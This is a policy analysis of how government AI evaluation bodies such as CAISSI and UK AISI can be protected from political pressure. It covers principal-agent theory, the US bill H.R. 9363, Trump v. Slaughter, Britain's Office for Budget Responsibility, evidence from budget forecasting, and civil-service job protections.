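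If the chance that anyone uses the findings falls to 0.4, the break-even point rises to five years, and even the official with four years ahead has no reason to learn. A permanent job is a poor incentive for the people an agency most needs if nobody listens to the agency, so a government can erode its evaluators' expertise without dismissing anyone, simply by ignoring what they find.

### Who stays

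The drawback of expertise in this model is that the experts have strong views about policy. The legislature can have unskilled officials who soon leave, or skilled ones who want to move policy in their own direction. It can't have the neutral experts Kaufman described, because nothing it can offer persuades the model's neutral officials to acquire expertise. Gailmard and Patty call the result "politicized competence", meaning that the staff have political aims of their own, whether or not any minister interferes with them.

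This conclusion depends on strong assumptions. Gailmard and Patty rule out paying officials directly for expertise, partly because the US civil service has made little use of such payments. They also assume that officials and legislators want different policies. If everybody agreed, zealots would become experts and do exactly what the legislature wanted, but Gailmard and Patty think complete agreement is rare.

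Something like this selection probably happens at UK AISI, where many of the staff could earn far more in industry. Some may just prefer the work. But the larger the pay gap, the more likely those who accept it are to care strongly about AI risk, national security or some other cause. According to the model, raising salaries would help keep the experts, as long as the government didn't outbid industry and give the slackers a reason to stay too, which is very unlikely given current salaries.

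Strong views do less damage to testing than to policymaking, because a tester can't choose the score the way a zealot with enough discretion can choose the policy in the model. A tester who believes that AI is dangerous also has a good reason to want accurate results, since false alarms take attention away from real threats. But that tester can still pick alarming scenarios, try harder to get past one developer's safeguards than another's, or write a frightening summary. Insulation should therefore come with checks on how testers choose and interpret tests, and those checks matter more than trying to hire people with no opinions.

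Hiring only zealots can also discourage officials from acquiring expertise. Gailmard and Patty show that if almost every possible successor cares about policy, each official can leave the learning to someone else. A tester who expects an equally committed replacement can take a job in industry without worrying that the work will suffer.

Politicians can safely give more discretion to officials whose preferences are closer to their own, which Gersen describes as the ally principle. They may therefore want to solve the problem by appointing people who share their views. Appointing allies would work badly for an evaluation body, because a government's allies will be its successor's opponents, and outsiders would have less reason to trust the results. It also may not produce the most expertise. Gersen cites work by Jonathan Bendor and Adam Meirowitz in which officials who disagree with the politicians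 are more willing to make the effort to learn, so politicians sometimes do better to rely on them.

Officials with a different outlook can also get better evidence out of companies. *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators* (Tai 2013) describes a company that does research to win approval, and the more effort it makes, the more accurate the evidence is. The political leader and the agency would agree on the right decision if they knew the facts, but the agency starts out more sceptical and demands stronger proof. If the company can go straight to the leader, it may do only enough research to convince her. She can get better evidence by letting the agency decide, or by refusing to hear from the company except through the agency. Tai's example is drug approval, where Congress might accept a trial that the Food and Drug Administration would consider too weak.

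An AI developer that had to satisfy sceptical testers would have a similar reason to do careful safety research, but a company that faces an impossible standard will stop trying to meet it. The incentive also depends on the leader refusing direct appeals from developers, and here the argument fits AI badly. Burnham and Trump both deal directly with the heads of AI companies, who can try to persuade them without first convincing the testers.

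### Skills that age and skills that travel

Long tenure is valuable in Gailmard and Patty's model because a skill remains useful, but skills in AI testing may not remain useful for long. UK AISI, for example, has already had to move on from undefended cyber ranges. Knowing how to build a range is still useful after that range is obsolete, but some of what testers learn must go out of date within a year or two.

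To include this in the simplified condition, suppose the skill is worth 3 in the first year and its value halves each year after that, with the other numbers as before. Four years in post now bring 2.4 + 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 4.5, which is less than the cost of 6. Staying longer would not help, because the total never exceeds 4.8. Reducing the cost of learning works much better. If the employer gave staff enough time and computing power to halve that cost to 3, a two-year stay, worth 3.6, would be enough.

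Industry also wants many of the same skills. Gailmard and Patty limit their argument to expertise that loses some of its value when an official leaves government, and note that the job market already rewards people for learning anything fully portable. People can sell developers their skill at breaking an AI model's safeguards, so they will probably learn it with or without tenure. Tenure matters more for knowledge such as what the security agencies need from a test, or how to keep results comparable from year to year.

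In the model, only zealots become experts, provided that expertise does not raise officials' outside pay so much that slackers acquire it too. In AI, it may well raise pay that much. Ambitious people with no strong views might join an evaluation body, become excellent testers and leave for a developer after two years. The government would get its experts, but some of them would be reluctant to offend a future employer.

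Even people who come for a short tour need some protection. Consider a skill that costs 4, doesn't age, and otherwise has the original numbers. A guaranteed two-year contract makes it worth learning, because 0.8 × 3 × 2 = 4.8. If the official has only a 50% chance of surviving into the second year, the expected stay is a year and a half, the return falls to 3.6, and the skill is no longer worth the effort. So evaluation bodies may not need to offer jobs for life, but they do need to convince people that they won't lose their jobs early because of what they find. (Field evidence on appointees and turnover bears on how much this matters in practice.)

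### A principal who prefers not to know

Bawn's analysis and Gailmard and Patty's both put a legislature in charge. But the main threat to an American evaluation body comes from the president and the officials he appoints, who may not want what Congress wants. The theory requires testers to have both influence and job security, and if Congress grants the influence while the White House controls the jobs, neither can provide both alone. Gersen notes that politicians who expect to lose power have more reason to insulate an agency, because doing so protects their policy from their successors.

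The models also assume that whoever designs the agency is harmed by technical error and wants to reduce it. Pritchett (2002) explains in *It Pays to be Ignorant* why this can be false. People who advocate a public programme have a reason to avoid rigorous evaluation of it, because a credible estimate of its effects could lose them political support. A president promoting AI exports is in a similar position, at least when the findings will be public.

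This changes the answer to the first example. Suppose a minister cares much less about technical errors than the public does, so that the 9 becomes a 1. The loss is now (1 − *a*)² + 3*a*², and the best *a* falls from 0.75 to 0.25. If the minister doesn't care about technical errors at all, it falls to zero. The arithmetic is still correct, but it now gives the best design for the minister, while the public is still harmed by the errors. Such a minister could follow the theory perfectly and choose an evaluation body with almost no independence. The public would struggle to notice, especially if the minister also controlled what the testers published.

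## Legal basis and place in government

The law affects how easily ministers can keep evaluators weak if they would rather not know what a model can do. As a rule, whoever creates an evaluation body can rename it, move it or close it by the same kind of act, so another announcement is enough if the body was created by announcement, but a new law is needed if it was created by law.

### From a minister's unit to a legislature's office

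| Legal form | Who can rename, move or abolish it | By what act | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit created by ministerial decision | The minister or head of government | An announcement or internal order | CAISSI, UK AISI |
| Unit named in statute | The legislature | A new law | The centre proposed in H.R. 9363 |
| Separate agency within a department | The legislature, if a statute created the agency | A new law | NIST |
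| Independent agency | The legislature | A new law | US Federal Trade Commission |
| Body serving the legislature | The legislature | A new law | US Congressional Budget Office |

A law protects a body because no politician can change the law alone. In the United States, both chambers of Congress must pass the change, and the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must override a veto. The four forms that are based on a law differ mainly in who chooses and dismisses the head and who can give orders to the staff.

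CAISSI has the weakest legal basis. The executive created it and Congress has never formally authorised it, as reported in FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it in 2025 without asking Congress, and he could also share control of it without asking. According to CNA, around April 2026 he invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By October the White House was planning to have three senior CAISSI officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross. If this is right, the president's staff gained a role in running CAISSI without a vote in Congress or a published order.

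UK AISI is in the same legal position. It is a directorate of a ministry, and no Act of Parliament establishes it. Ministers changed its name in February 2025, and a prime minister could move it to another department in the next reshuffle.

The EU AI Office falls between a ministerial unit and a unit named in statute. The European Commission set it up by its own decision in January 2024. The AI Act, which became law later that year, names the Office but treats it as a function of the Commission. The Commission can therefore reorganise the staff as it likes, but it can't drop the duties the Act imposes unless the European Parliament and the member states amend the law.

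The Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who have more protection than the Office's staff. The Commission chooses up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. The Act forbids them to take instructions from anyone about their work. If they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at European level, they can send the Office a "qualified alert". The Commission doesn't have to act on the alert, but it would make it harder for a commissioner to claim later that nobody had given a warning. The panel's weakness is that it only advises the Office, so the people who do the daily testing still answer to the Commission.

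Naming a unit in statute stops a minister from closing it. The minister can still leave the top job empty, give the staff little to do and ask for no money, and a hollow unit may satisfy the law. A separate agency is somewhat better protected. NIST, for example, has its own founding statute, and the Senate has to confirm its head, although the president can still dismiss that person. (The label means less in Britain, where ministers can set up an "executive agency" without an Act and close it the same way.)

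Traditionally, the president could dismiss the leaders of an independent agency only for misconduct or neglect, but the US Supreme Court largely removed that protection in 2026. At the Congressional Budget Office, congressional leaders appoint the director for a four-year term, and either chamber can remove him or her. The president has no say, but the office still answers to politicians. A body that Congress controls in this way also can't enforce the law, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that enforcement belongs to the executive. It could test AI models and publish the results, but it couldn't order a developer to withdraw a model.

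Legal form explains little about how CAISSI and UK AISI behave today. They have almost the same legal basis, yet UK AISI publishes regularly and CAISSI has stopped. An informal body can evidently do good work as long as ministers want it to. A statute would help protect that work if a later minister didn't support it, but it may also make arrangements hard to change in a field that changes every few months.

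### H.R. 9363 and an unwelcome finding

The U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363, 2026) is the most developed plan for giving CAISSI a legal basis. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 18 June with support from both parties. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated 22 June, rewrote the whole bill. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that the committee's approval was unanimous, and its account matches the substitute text, including the centre's new name and budget.

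The bill then stalled. By mid-September it had not reached the House floor, and Obernolte hoped to combine it with related bills in time for a December vote (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). At the start of December there was no sign of that vote. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) listed only chip export limits as AI business the outgoing Congress might take up. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January has to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so Obernolte will need their help to revive the bill.

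Suppose the June text became law, the centre found that a leading American model could break into company networks, and the commerce secretary wanted to suppress the finding.

The bill requires the secretary to set up the centre inside NIST under the name "Center for AI Security and Innovation", so the secretary couldn't close it. That would also end the practice of renaming it by announcement. The bill's entry for the table of contents still uses the 2025 name, however, and the president has since imposed a third name.

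The director would be easy to replace. The secretary appoints the director through an under secretary, and the director need only have relevant experience and be qualified to advise and lead. The text sets no fixed term, does not limit removal and does not require a Senate vote. It would not have prevented the dismissal of CAISSI's head in April, four days into the job. The secretary has three months to make the first appointment, but there is no deadline for filling later vacancies.

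Before being dismissed, the director could bypass the secretary by sending assessments straight to the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The White House would also have to include the director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy. This protects a finding from being suppressed within the Commerce Department, but it doesn't help if the pressure comes from the White House, because both offices work for the president. Congress would get its annual report from the secretary, not the director. That report would have to cover new capabilities that could affect national security, so a secretary who left the finding out would at least risk a confrontation with the committees.

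The bill also lets the director release any evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate", which gives the choice to a technical official instead of a politician. But the director has no duty to publish and no deadline, and a hint from a secretary who can dismiss the director may be enough to stop a release. If the law required publication within, say, 60 days, failing to publish would break it, and outsiders would know when to complain.

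The developer would have some control over publication too. The centre couldn't release information that a company had supplied unless the company agreed, and nobody could get it through a freedom-of-information request. The test results are arguably the centre's own work, so the company probably couldn't veto the finding itself. But a useful report describes which version the centre tested and which safeguards were off, and a company could withhold consent for details like these. The bill would also stop federal, state and local governments from using the company's information to regulate its related activities. These protections should make developers more willing to cooperate with a body that can't compel them, but they also make the evidence harder to use in a decision.

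NIST's review procedures offer better protection. The director has to follow them for the centre's publications, as far as the director considers this practicable and appropriate. If other scientists have checked a report, an official will find it harder to slip in a changed number or a misleading conclusion, and staff have a professional reason to refuse such changes. However, the bill doesn't forbid a political check after the scientific review, and a slow review can be an excuse for delay.

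Besides measuring risks, the centre's official purposes include supporting continued American leadership in AI research, development and evaluation. The secretary could also argue, then, that publishing bad news about an American model would work against that aim. Separating the testing job from the promotional one would remove this excuse.

The bill authorises $20 million a year for the centre for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, compared with the $10 million at most that Congress provided for 2026. Congress would still have to approve the money each year. Obernolte himself called $20 million insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

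The bill also lets the secretary study whether the centre should move to an agency of the Commerce Department or become one itself. Any such study would have to go to two congressional committees within 30 days. Becoming an agency could put some distance between the evaluators and the secretary. But the secretary, who would lose control, decides whether to conduct the study.

The section expires five years after it becomes law. If the president signed it in December 2026, it would lapse in December 2031, three months into the last fiscal year for which it authorises money. The centre would then depend on the executive's goodwill again. A sunset clause makes Congress reconsider whether the arrangement still suits the technology, but it also gives the evaluators a reason to avoid offending whichever party controls Congress when renewal is due.

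### What Trump v. Slaughter leaves possible

The most obvious fix for H.R. 9363 would be a clause allowing the secretary or the president to dismiss the director only for a good reason. Congress's power to write such clauses has been less certain since 29 June 2026.

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The statute allowed him to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He accused her of none of these and told her that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that independent agencies had relied on.

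Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president. Officials who use that power act on the president's behalf, so the president must be able to dismiss them at will. The FTC exercises executive power because it makes binding rules, enforces them through its own proceedings and sues companies in federal court. Members of dozens of other agencies have similar protections against dismissal, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that they probably now serve at the president's pleasure. The three dissenting justices thought that neither the Constitution's text nor its history supported this rule.

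The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, is the main exception. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four not to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, one of its governors, while her case continued. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* (2026) explains that the majority read "cause" to mean unfitness for the post rather than a wish for a more agreeable replacement. The exception rests on the example of the first two national banks, which influenced monetary policy in the country's early decades without full presidential control. Evaluation bodies have no comparable history. NIST has been part of an executive department since Congress created it in 1901.

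Two other arguments for independence are more promising for evaluators. First, the Court did not define the limits of executive power, and it acknowledged that some offices might exercise none. It cited an older distinction between going to court to enforce the law and work "of an investigative and informative nature". A body that tests models with their developers' consent and reports its findings makes no rules and brings no lawsuits, so its head might not exercise executive power. This argument is plausible, but weaker for a centre inside the Commerce Department, which the president undoubtedly controls. Second, the Court mentioned functions "traditionally handled outside the Executive Branch". Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) gives agencies serving Congress as an example that might fall outside the rule.

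If Congress lets a testing body block dangerous models, it gives that body executive power and probably can no longer protect its head from being fired by the president. For example, Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants an independent AI safety agency. If that agency could give orders to companies, the president could probably dismiss its leaders even if the statute forbade it.

The director's rank offers the other possible basis for a removal limit. *Slaughter* concerned a principal officer, whose work no other officer supervises. H.R. 9363's director would work under the commerce secretary and so would be either an inferior officer or an ordinary employee. In *United States v. Perkins*, the Court held that Congress may restrict the removal of inferior officers if it lets a department head appoint them, and H.R. 9363 gives the secretary that power. Bednar (2026) argues in *Slaughter's Silence*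 that *Slaughter*, properly read, leaves *Perkins* intact. He also warns that Roberts wrote about the president's "subordinates" in general, without the reassurance about the civil service that earlier opinions had included. Congress would therefore have a respectable legal argument for adding a removal limit to the bill, but it couldn't be sure that the courts would enforce it.

Rules about procedure look safer. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. Congress could require a board to have a quorum, or votes from both parties, before it acts. For an evaluation body this could backfire, since one party's members could block an unwelcome report. By the same logic, Congress could require evaluators to record their test plan in advance and publish by a fixed date. A president could still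 dismiss the director, but the successor would have the same duties.

### The June order and the rival bills

H.R. 9363 would strengthen the testing centre at NIST, but other American measures would give the main work to other bodies. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), does not mention CAISSI. It calls for a secret set of tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The Treasury and the cyber-defence agency CISA share responsibility for the programme, while the Commerce Department, through NIST, is only one of the parties to consult.

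Under the order, developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing. An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), and the administration shortened the period after an internal argument.

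An executive order can change agencies' work overnight but is equally easy to cancel. President Biden signed one on AI safety on 30 October 2023, and Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some tasks in the June order resemble those in Biden's. It also notes that the June order provides no new money and leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. The June order expressly creates no enforceable rights, so a developer or a member of the public couldn't sue if the government skipped a test.

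Two days after the order, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act. It would have put CAISSI into law with $100 million a year for three years, five times the yearly sum in H.R. 9363. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the centre would also have certified private organisations to audit the largest developers. When the sponsors split the draft into 11 bills, they put the testing centre in H.R. 9363, which denied it any regulatory authority, and the audits in the FRONTIER Act. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the auditors. Under the bill, the commerce secretary could also suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk".

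The split probably helps the evaluators. If the centre licensed auditors, every company that lost a licence would have a reason to complain to the White House, and the centre would exercise the kind of power that *Slaughter* reserves for the president. But the same secretary would oversee the testers and decide whether to suspend a model. A secretary who didn't want to act would have a reason to discourage findings that made inaction look negligent.

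The American AI Security Act would make testing compulsory and assign it to the NSA. MeriTalk reports that Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological threats, and could extend the review by another 30. The company would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it without doing so if the government missed its deadline.

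The deadline prevents an administration from holding up a rival's model indefinitely. It also lets an administration help a favoured company by doing nothing for 30 or 60 days, without anyone having to falsify a result. Requiring unfinished reviews to be published as unfinished would make this easier to notice.

| Measure | Who tests or audits | Must developers take part? | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|
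| June 2 order | NSA, with other agencies | No | In force |
| H.R. 9363 | Centre at NIST | No | Approved by committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private auditors | Yes | In committee |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Yes | In committee |

In some respects, the NSA would be a more secure place for AI evaluators than NIST. It is large and well funded, and the armed forces depend on it, so a president who dislikes a test result is unlikely to abolish the agency. President Truman created it in 1952 with a secret memorandum, which shows that an agency can become practically permanent without being founded by statute. But its director is a serving officer under the president's command, and most of its work is classified. Putting evaluators there may protect the ability to test models well, while making it much harder for the public to learn the results.

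Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who may chair the Intelligence Committee in the next Congress, would keep NIST in the lead. His SAFE AI Act would have NIST run a process for testing and verifying models. A bill text from Warner's office (2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board for testing before public release. Congress will therefore have to decide which institution should be responsible and whether tests should be voluntary or compulsory.

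### Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility

Britain already has a statutory body for official analysts whose results can embarrass ministers. Until 2010, chancellors published the Treasury's economic forecasts, and opponents often suspected them of adjusting the numbers to suit the budget. That year a new government created the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), and Parliament gave it a legal basis in the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011.

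The Act protects the forecasters and their findings. It requires the OBR to produce forecasts at least twice a year and to work objectively, transparently and impartially. The OBR has complete discretion over how it does this, within its remit, and a right to any government information it reasonably needs. The chancellor appoints the three economists who lead it, but can neither appoint nor dismiss them without the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which includes opposition MPs.

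In return, the OBR must base its forecasts on the government's actual policies and may not examine what alternatives would do. Economists at the Congressional Budget Office also say they stick to their methods and keep silent about policy, but in Britain this is a legal duty.

In September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, then the chancellor, announced large tax cuts without publishing an OBR forecast alongside them, although the OBR had offered to prepare one. The Act required two forecasts a year but left their timing largely to the chancellor. This gap let him make the decision before the OBR had assessed it, without having to alter a finding or dismiss anyone. Government bond prices fell sharply in the following days, partly for other reasons, and he lost his job within weeks.

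Parliament closed the gap with the Budget Responsibility Act 2024. The Treasury must now request an OBR assessment before it announces any very large tax or spending measure, and if it doesn't, the OBR must produce one anyway. Emergency measures are exempt. An equivalent rule for AI would bar the government from adopting or approving a frontier model until the evaluators have reported on it, and would require them to report even if a minister does not ask.

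A law for UK AISI could copy most of this design, including the committee's role in dismissals, but the right to information would have to bind developers as well as ministries. The OBR needs data that the government already holds, whereas UK AISI needs models that belong to private companies.

### Evidence from budget forecasts

Budget forecasting provides better evidence on independence than AI testing does, because many governments have published forecasts for years and anyone can compare them with what happened. The economist Jeffrey Frankel did this for 33 countries in an article of 2011. Governments were too optimistic on average, and more so the further ahead they looked:

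| Years ahead | Average overestimate of the budget balance (percentage points of GDP) | Average overestimate of growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The bias was larger in booms, when governments assumed that the boom would last. It was also larger in countries subject to the euro area's budget rules. Those rules penalise excessive deficits, and a government can appear to comply by forecasting that its deficit will soon shrink.

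Chile was Frankel's main counterexample. Its government has to meet a target for the budget balance after adjusting for the state of the economy and the price of copper, its main export. Ministers set the target, but panels of outside experts estimate the economy's trend output and the long-run copper price, the two numbers most open to wishful thinking. Chile's official forecasts were not too optimistic on average, even during booms, and it saved money in the years before the 2008 crisis. This resembles the division of labour suggested for evaluators, in which a minister sets the threshold and independent experts supply the measurements.

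Later work supports the idea, though the causes are less certain. In 2013 Frankel and Jesse Schreger found that euro-area governments were especially over-optimistic when their deficits were above the limit of 3% of GDP. The bias was smaller in countries where an independent institution supplied the budget forecasts. Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues reported in 2019 that countries with independent fiscal councils made more accurate and less optimistic forecasts, and were more likely to follow their budget rules. An earlier paper by Debrun and Tidiane Kinda found that effective councils tend to operate free from political control, produce or assess forecasts, and be prominent in public debate, so a council without these features may achieve little.

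These are mostly correlations. Governments that create a strong fiscal council may already be more honest about their budgets, so the council may get credit for honesty that preceded it. Independence can also remove a politician's motive for error without preventing mistakes that are common across a profession. The OBR repeatedly overestimated British productivity growth during the 2010s, probably because, like many other forecasters, it expected a return to the earlier trend.

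Bias grows in model tests, as in forecasts, when a number has consequences, as a deficit forecast does under the 3% limit. If governments start to restrict every model that scores above a certain threshold, evaluators should expect the most pressure over models close to it, where the rules for counting a success will matter most.

Governments nearly always want an optimistic budget forecast, but the direction of pressure on AI evaluators depends on whether a minister is promoting a developer or fighting one. Errors in budget forecasts also become visible when the real deficit appears a year or two later. A test that misses a dangerous capability may go unnoticed until somebody misuses the model, and if nobody does, a false alarm may never be discovered. This makes an unreported bias easier to sustain in AI testing than in budgeting.

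The third difference, which favours the testers, is that counting how many times a model broke into a network is close to measurement, whereas a three-year forecast is largely judgment. Frankel found that the bias grows at longer horizons, where judgment matters most. The fiscal evidence therefore applies better to interpreting a test than to scoring it, because interpretation involves predicting what a model could do against real defenders a year from now.

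## Hiring and firing the head and the staff

A politician who chooses and dismisses the people who evaluate AI has less need to interfere with their results. Chile's expert panels, similarly, would protect its budget much less if a minister could dismiss anyone who forecast a low copper price. American law gives the head of CAISI almost no protection against dismissal. Its protection of the staff varies widely depending on how the government hired them.

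### CAISSI's three heads in 2026

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost the top job at CAISI in April, by most accounts four days after starting it. His replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, resigned in July. Arvind Raman then became acting head while remaining director of NIST, a job he had started three weeks earlier. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but the Associated Press found in November that there still wasn't one.

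The department has confirmed most of this sequence on the record. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes a department spokesman announcing Fall's selection, and two named spokespeople confirmed Fall's resignation and Raman's new role to Axios. Almost all the information about motives comes from anonymous officials, whose accounts don't fully agree.

*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that the White House abruptly asked Burns to resign and that some officials felt its feud with Anthropic was the reason. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a more specific Washington Post account, in which the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell's sources said instead that Burns was still going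 through the hiring process when the Commerce Department chose somebody else. An unnamed department official told her only that the department had decided to go in a different direction.

The Anthropic explanation is plausible because the company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the defence secretary had declared the company a supply-chain risk. But the first two accounts may share sources, and an official's feeling about why the White House acted is weaker evidence than a document would be.

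Less is known about why Fall resigned. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the administration gave no reason. An unnamed Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, but in an April statement the department had called him "the next Director" and praised the scientific leadership he would bring. He left about six weeks after officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, but nobody has documented a connection.

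The government replaced the head of its main AI testing body twice in about three months. The reasons may have been innocent, but no rule required anyone to explain them.

### Rules that could protect the head

A fixed term is the simplest protection, but it does not by itself prevent early dismissal. In *Parsons v. United States* (1897), the Supreme Court treated a four-year term as a limit on how long an official could stay, and let the president remove him sooner. President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of labour statistics, in 2025 despite her four-year term. A fixed term does make an early departure conspicuous. If Fall had been appointed for five years, the department could not have said that everyone had understood the job to be temporary. A five-year term would also span a presidential election, so a new president would have to dismiss the director openly instead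 of waiting for a vacancy.

One rule would let the president or the secretary dismiss CAISSI's director for any reason, but only after sending that reason to Congress in writing. Allowing removal only for cause would protect the director more, because a court could check whether the government's stated reason is true. The Supreme Court's decision in *Slaughter* leaves it unclear whether Congress could still give the director this stronger protection.

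Congress has tried the milder rule with inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside agencies. The president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing one. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without doing so. A federal judge ruled in September that this had broken the law, but declined to reinstate them, partly because Trump could send the notice and dismiss them again. A duty to give reasons does little to restrain a president willing to ignore it, but it might still discourage a commerce secretary who wants to avoid a hearing about why a director left after four days.

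Qualification rules limit who can be hired. They can keep out an unqualified loyalist, but they can't stop a politician from replacing one qualified person with another. Burns was an AI researcher. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall had spent years managing science at the Office of Naval Research, the Energy Department and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. Both would probably satisfy the loose requirements in H.R. 9363. A stricter rule requiring hands-on experience of testing frontier models might have favoured Burns. It would also push the government towards people who have worked at AI companies, since most of that experience is there.

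Appointing an acting head can undo all these protections, because someone who hopes to get the job permanently has a reason to avoid upsetting the person who will decide. Raman is in a different position because he already has a permanent post as director of NIST, which announced his confirmation on 6 July (NIST, 2026). But he also runs a large laboratory, so he has less time for CAISSI than a full-time head would. If he defends an unwelcome finding, he has to worry about NIST's whole budget as well as his own job. A separate CAISSI director could take some of that risk alone.

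The Vacancies Act limits how long an acting official can serve in most Senate-confirmed posts, usually to 210 days. CAISSI's head doesn't need Senate confirmation, so the secretary can leave an acting head in place indefinitely, and the Senate isn't responsible for the delay in appointing a permanent one. If Congress establishes CAISSI in law, it could copy the 210-day limit and let the senior career scientist take over when the time runs out.

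### Which American evaluators have job security

A director who comes and goes would matter less if the people who run the tests were secure. A federal agency can normally dismiss a permanent employee who has finished probation only for a reason connected with the work. It has to give 30 days' written notice and let the employee reply. The employee can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a tribunal outside the agency. (The board is itself less independent than it used to be. Trump dismissed one of its members in 2025, and after *Slaughter* he can probably dismiss any of them.)

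Many technical staff have less protection than this:

| Type of job | Protection | Easiest way to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent, after probation | Notice, a right to reply and an appeal | Abolish the post in a reorganisation |
| Permanent, on probation | Very little | Send a short written notice |
| Term appointment | Usually an appeal after the first year | Let the contract run out |
| Excepted service | Often an appeal after one or two years, but this varies | Act before those rights begin |
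| Schedule Policy/Career | No notice, right to reply or appeal to the board | Dismiss the employee |
| Loan from a university or non-profit | Whatever the home employer provides | End the loan |

Probation usually lasts a year, though some research scientists serve up to three. Since April 2025, an agency has had to certify that keeping a probationary employee is in the public interest, or the job ends automatically. A hostile manager can now remove a new tester by not signing the certification, where previously the manager had to dismiss them.

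The "excepted service" covers jobs that agencies fill outside the usual competitive process, often because the jobs require unusual skills. Some agencies can also pay specialists more, though the higher pay may come with weaker job protection. ARPA-E, an energy research agency, can set its own pay for technical staff and hire them outside the normal civil service laws, but usually for three years at a time.

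The AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, was especially vulnerable to dismissals in February 2025 because it was little more than a year old, so many of its staff were still on probation. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had just announced her departure, and NIST's director had left at the start of the year, so neither body had a permanent leader (Fortune, 2025). News reports warned that NIST was about to dismiss nearly 500 probationary employees, but it dismissed about 70 in early March. A federal judge soon ordered the Commerce Department and other agencies to reinstate the probationary workers they had dismissed. When an appeals court suspended that order in April, the department dismissed its workers again.

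These dismissals were part of a government-wide cut, and there is no sign that any test result prompted them. But they show how little protection new staff had. An administration that wanted to punish a team of testers could have included them in the same cut, and the testers would have struggled to prove that they were being punished.

### Schedule Policy/Career

Since June 2026, the government has also been able to dismiss some long-serving officials at will under Schedule Policy/Career, a job category for career staff whose work is confidential or involves making or advocating policy. Trump created the category in October 2020 as Schedule F. Biden cancelled it, and Trump revived it on his first day back in office. The federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued the final rule in February. About 94% of the more than 40,000 public comments on its proposal had opposed the change,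 according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026).

OPM had expected Schedule Policy/Career to cover about 50,000 people, but the president's first list covered roughly 8,000. Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, counted over 4,800 listed positions in 54 agencies. The Commerce Department was among the five with the most positions. OPM said that 97% of the employees were at or above GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary pay scale. Defense One (2026) found this percentage hard to check because the list identifies posts by internal codes.

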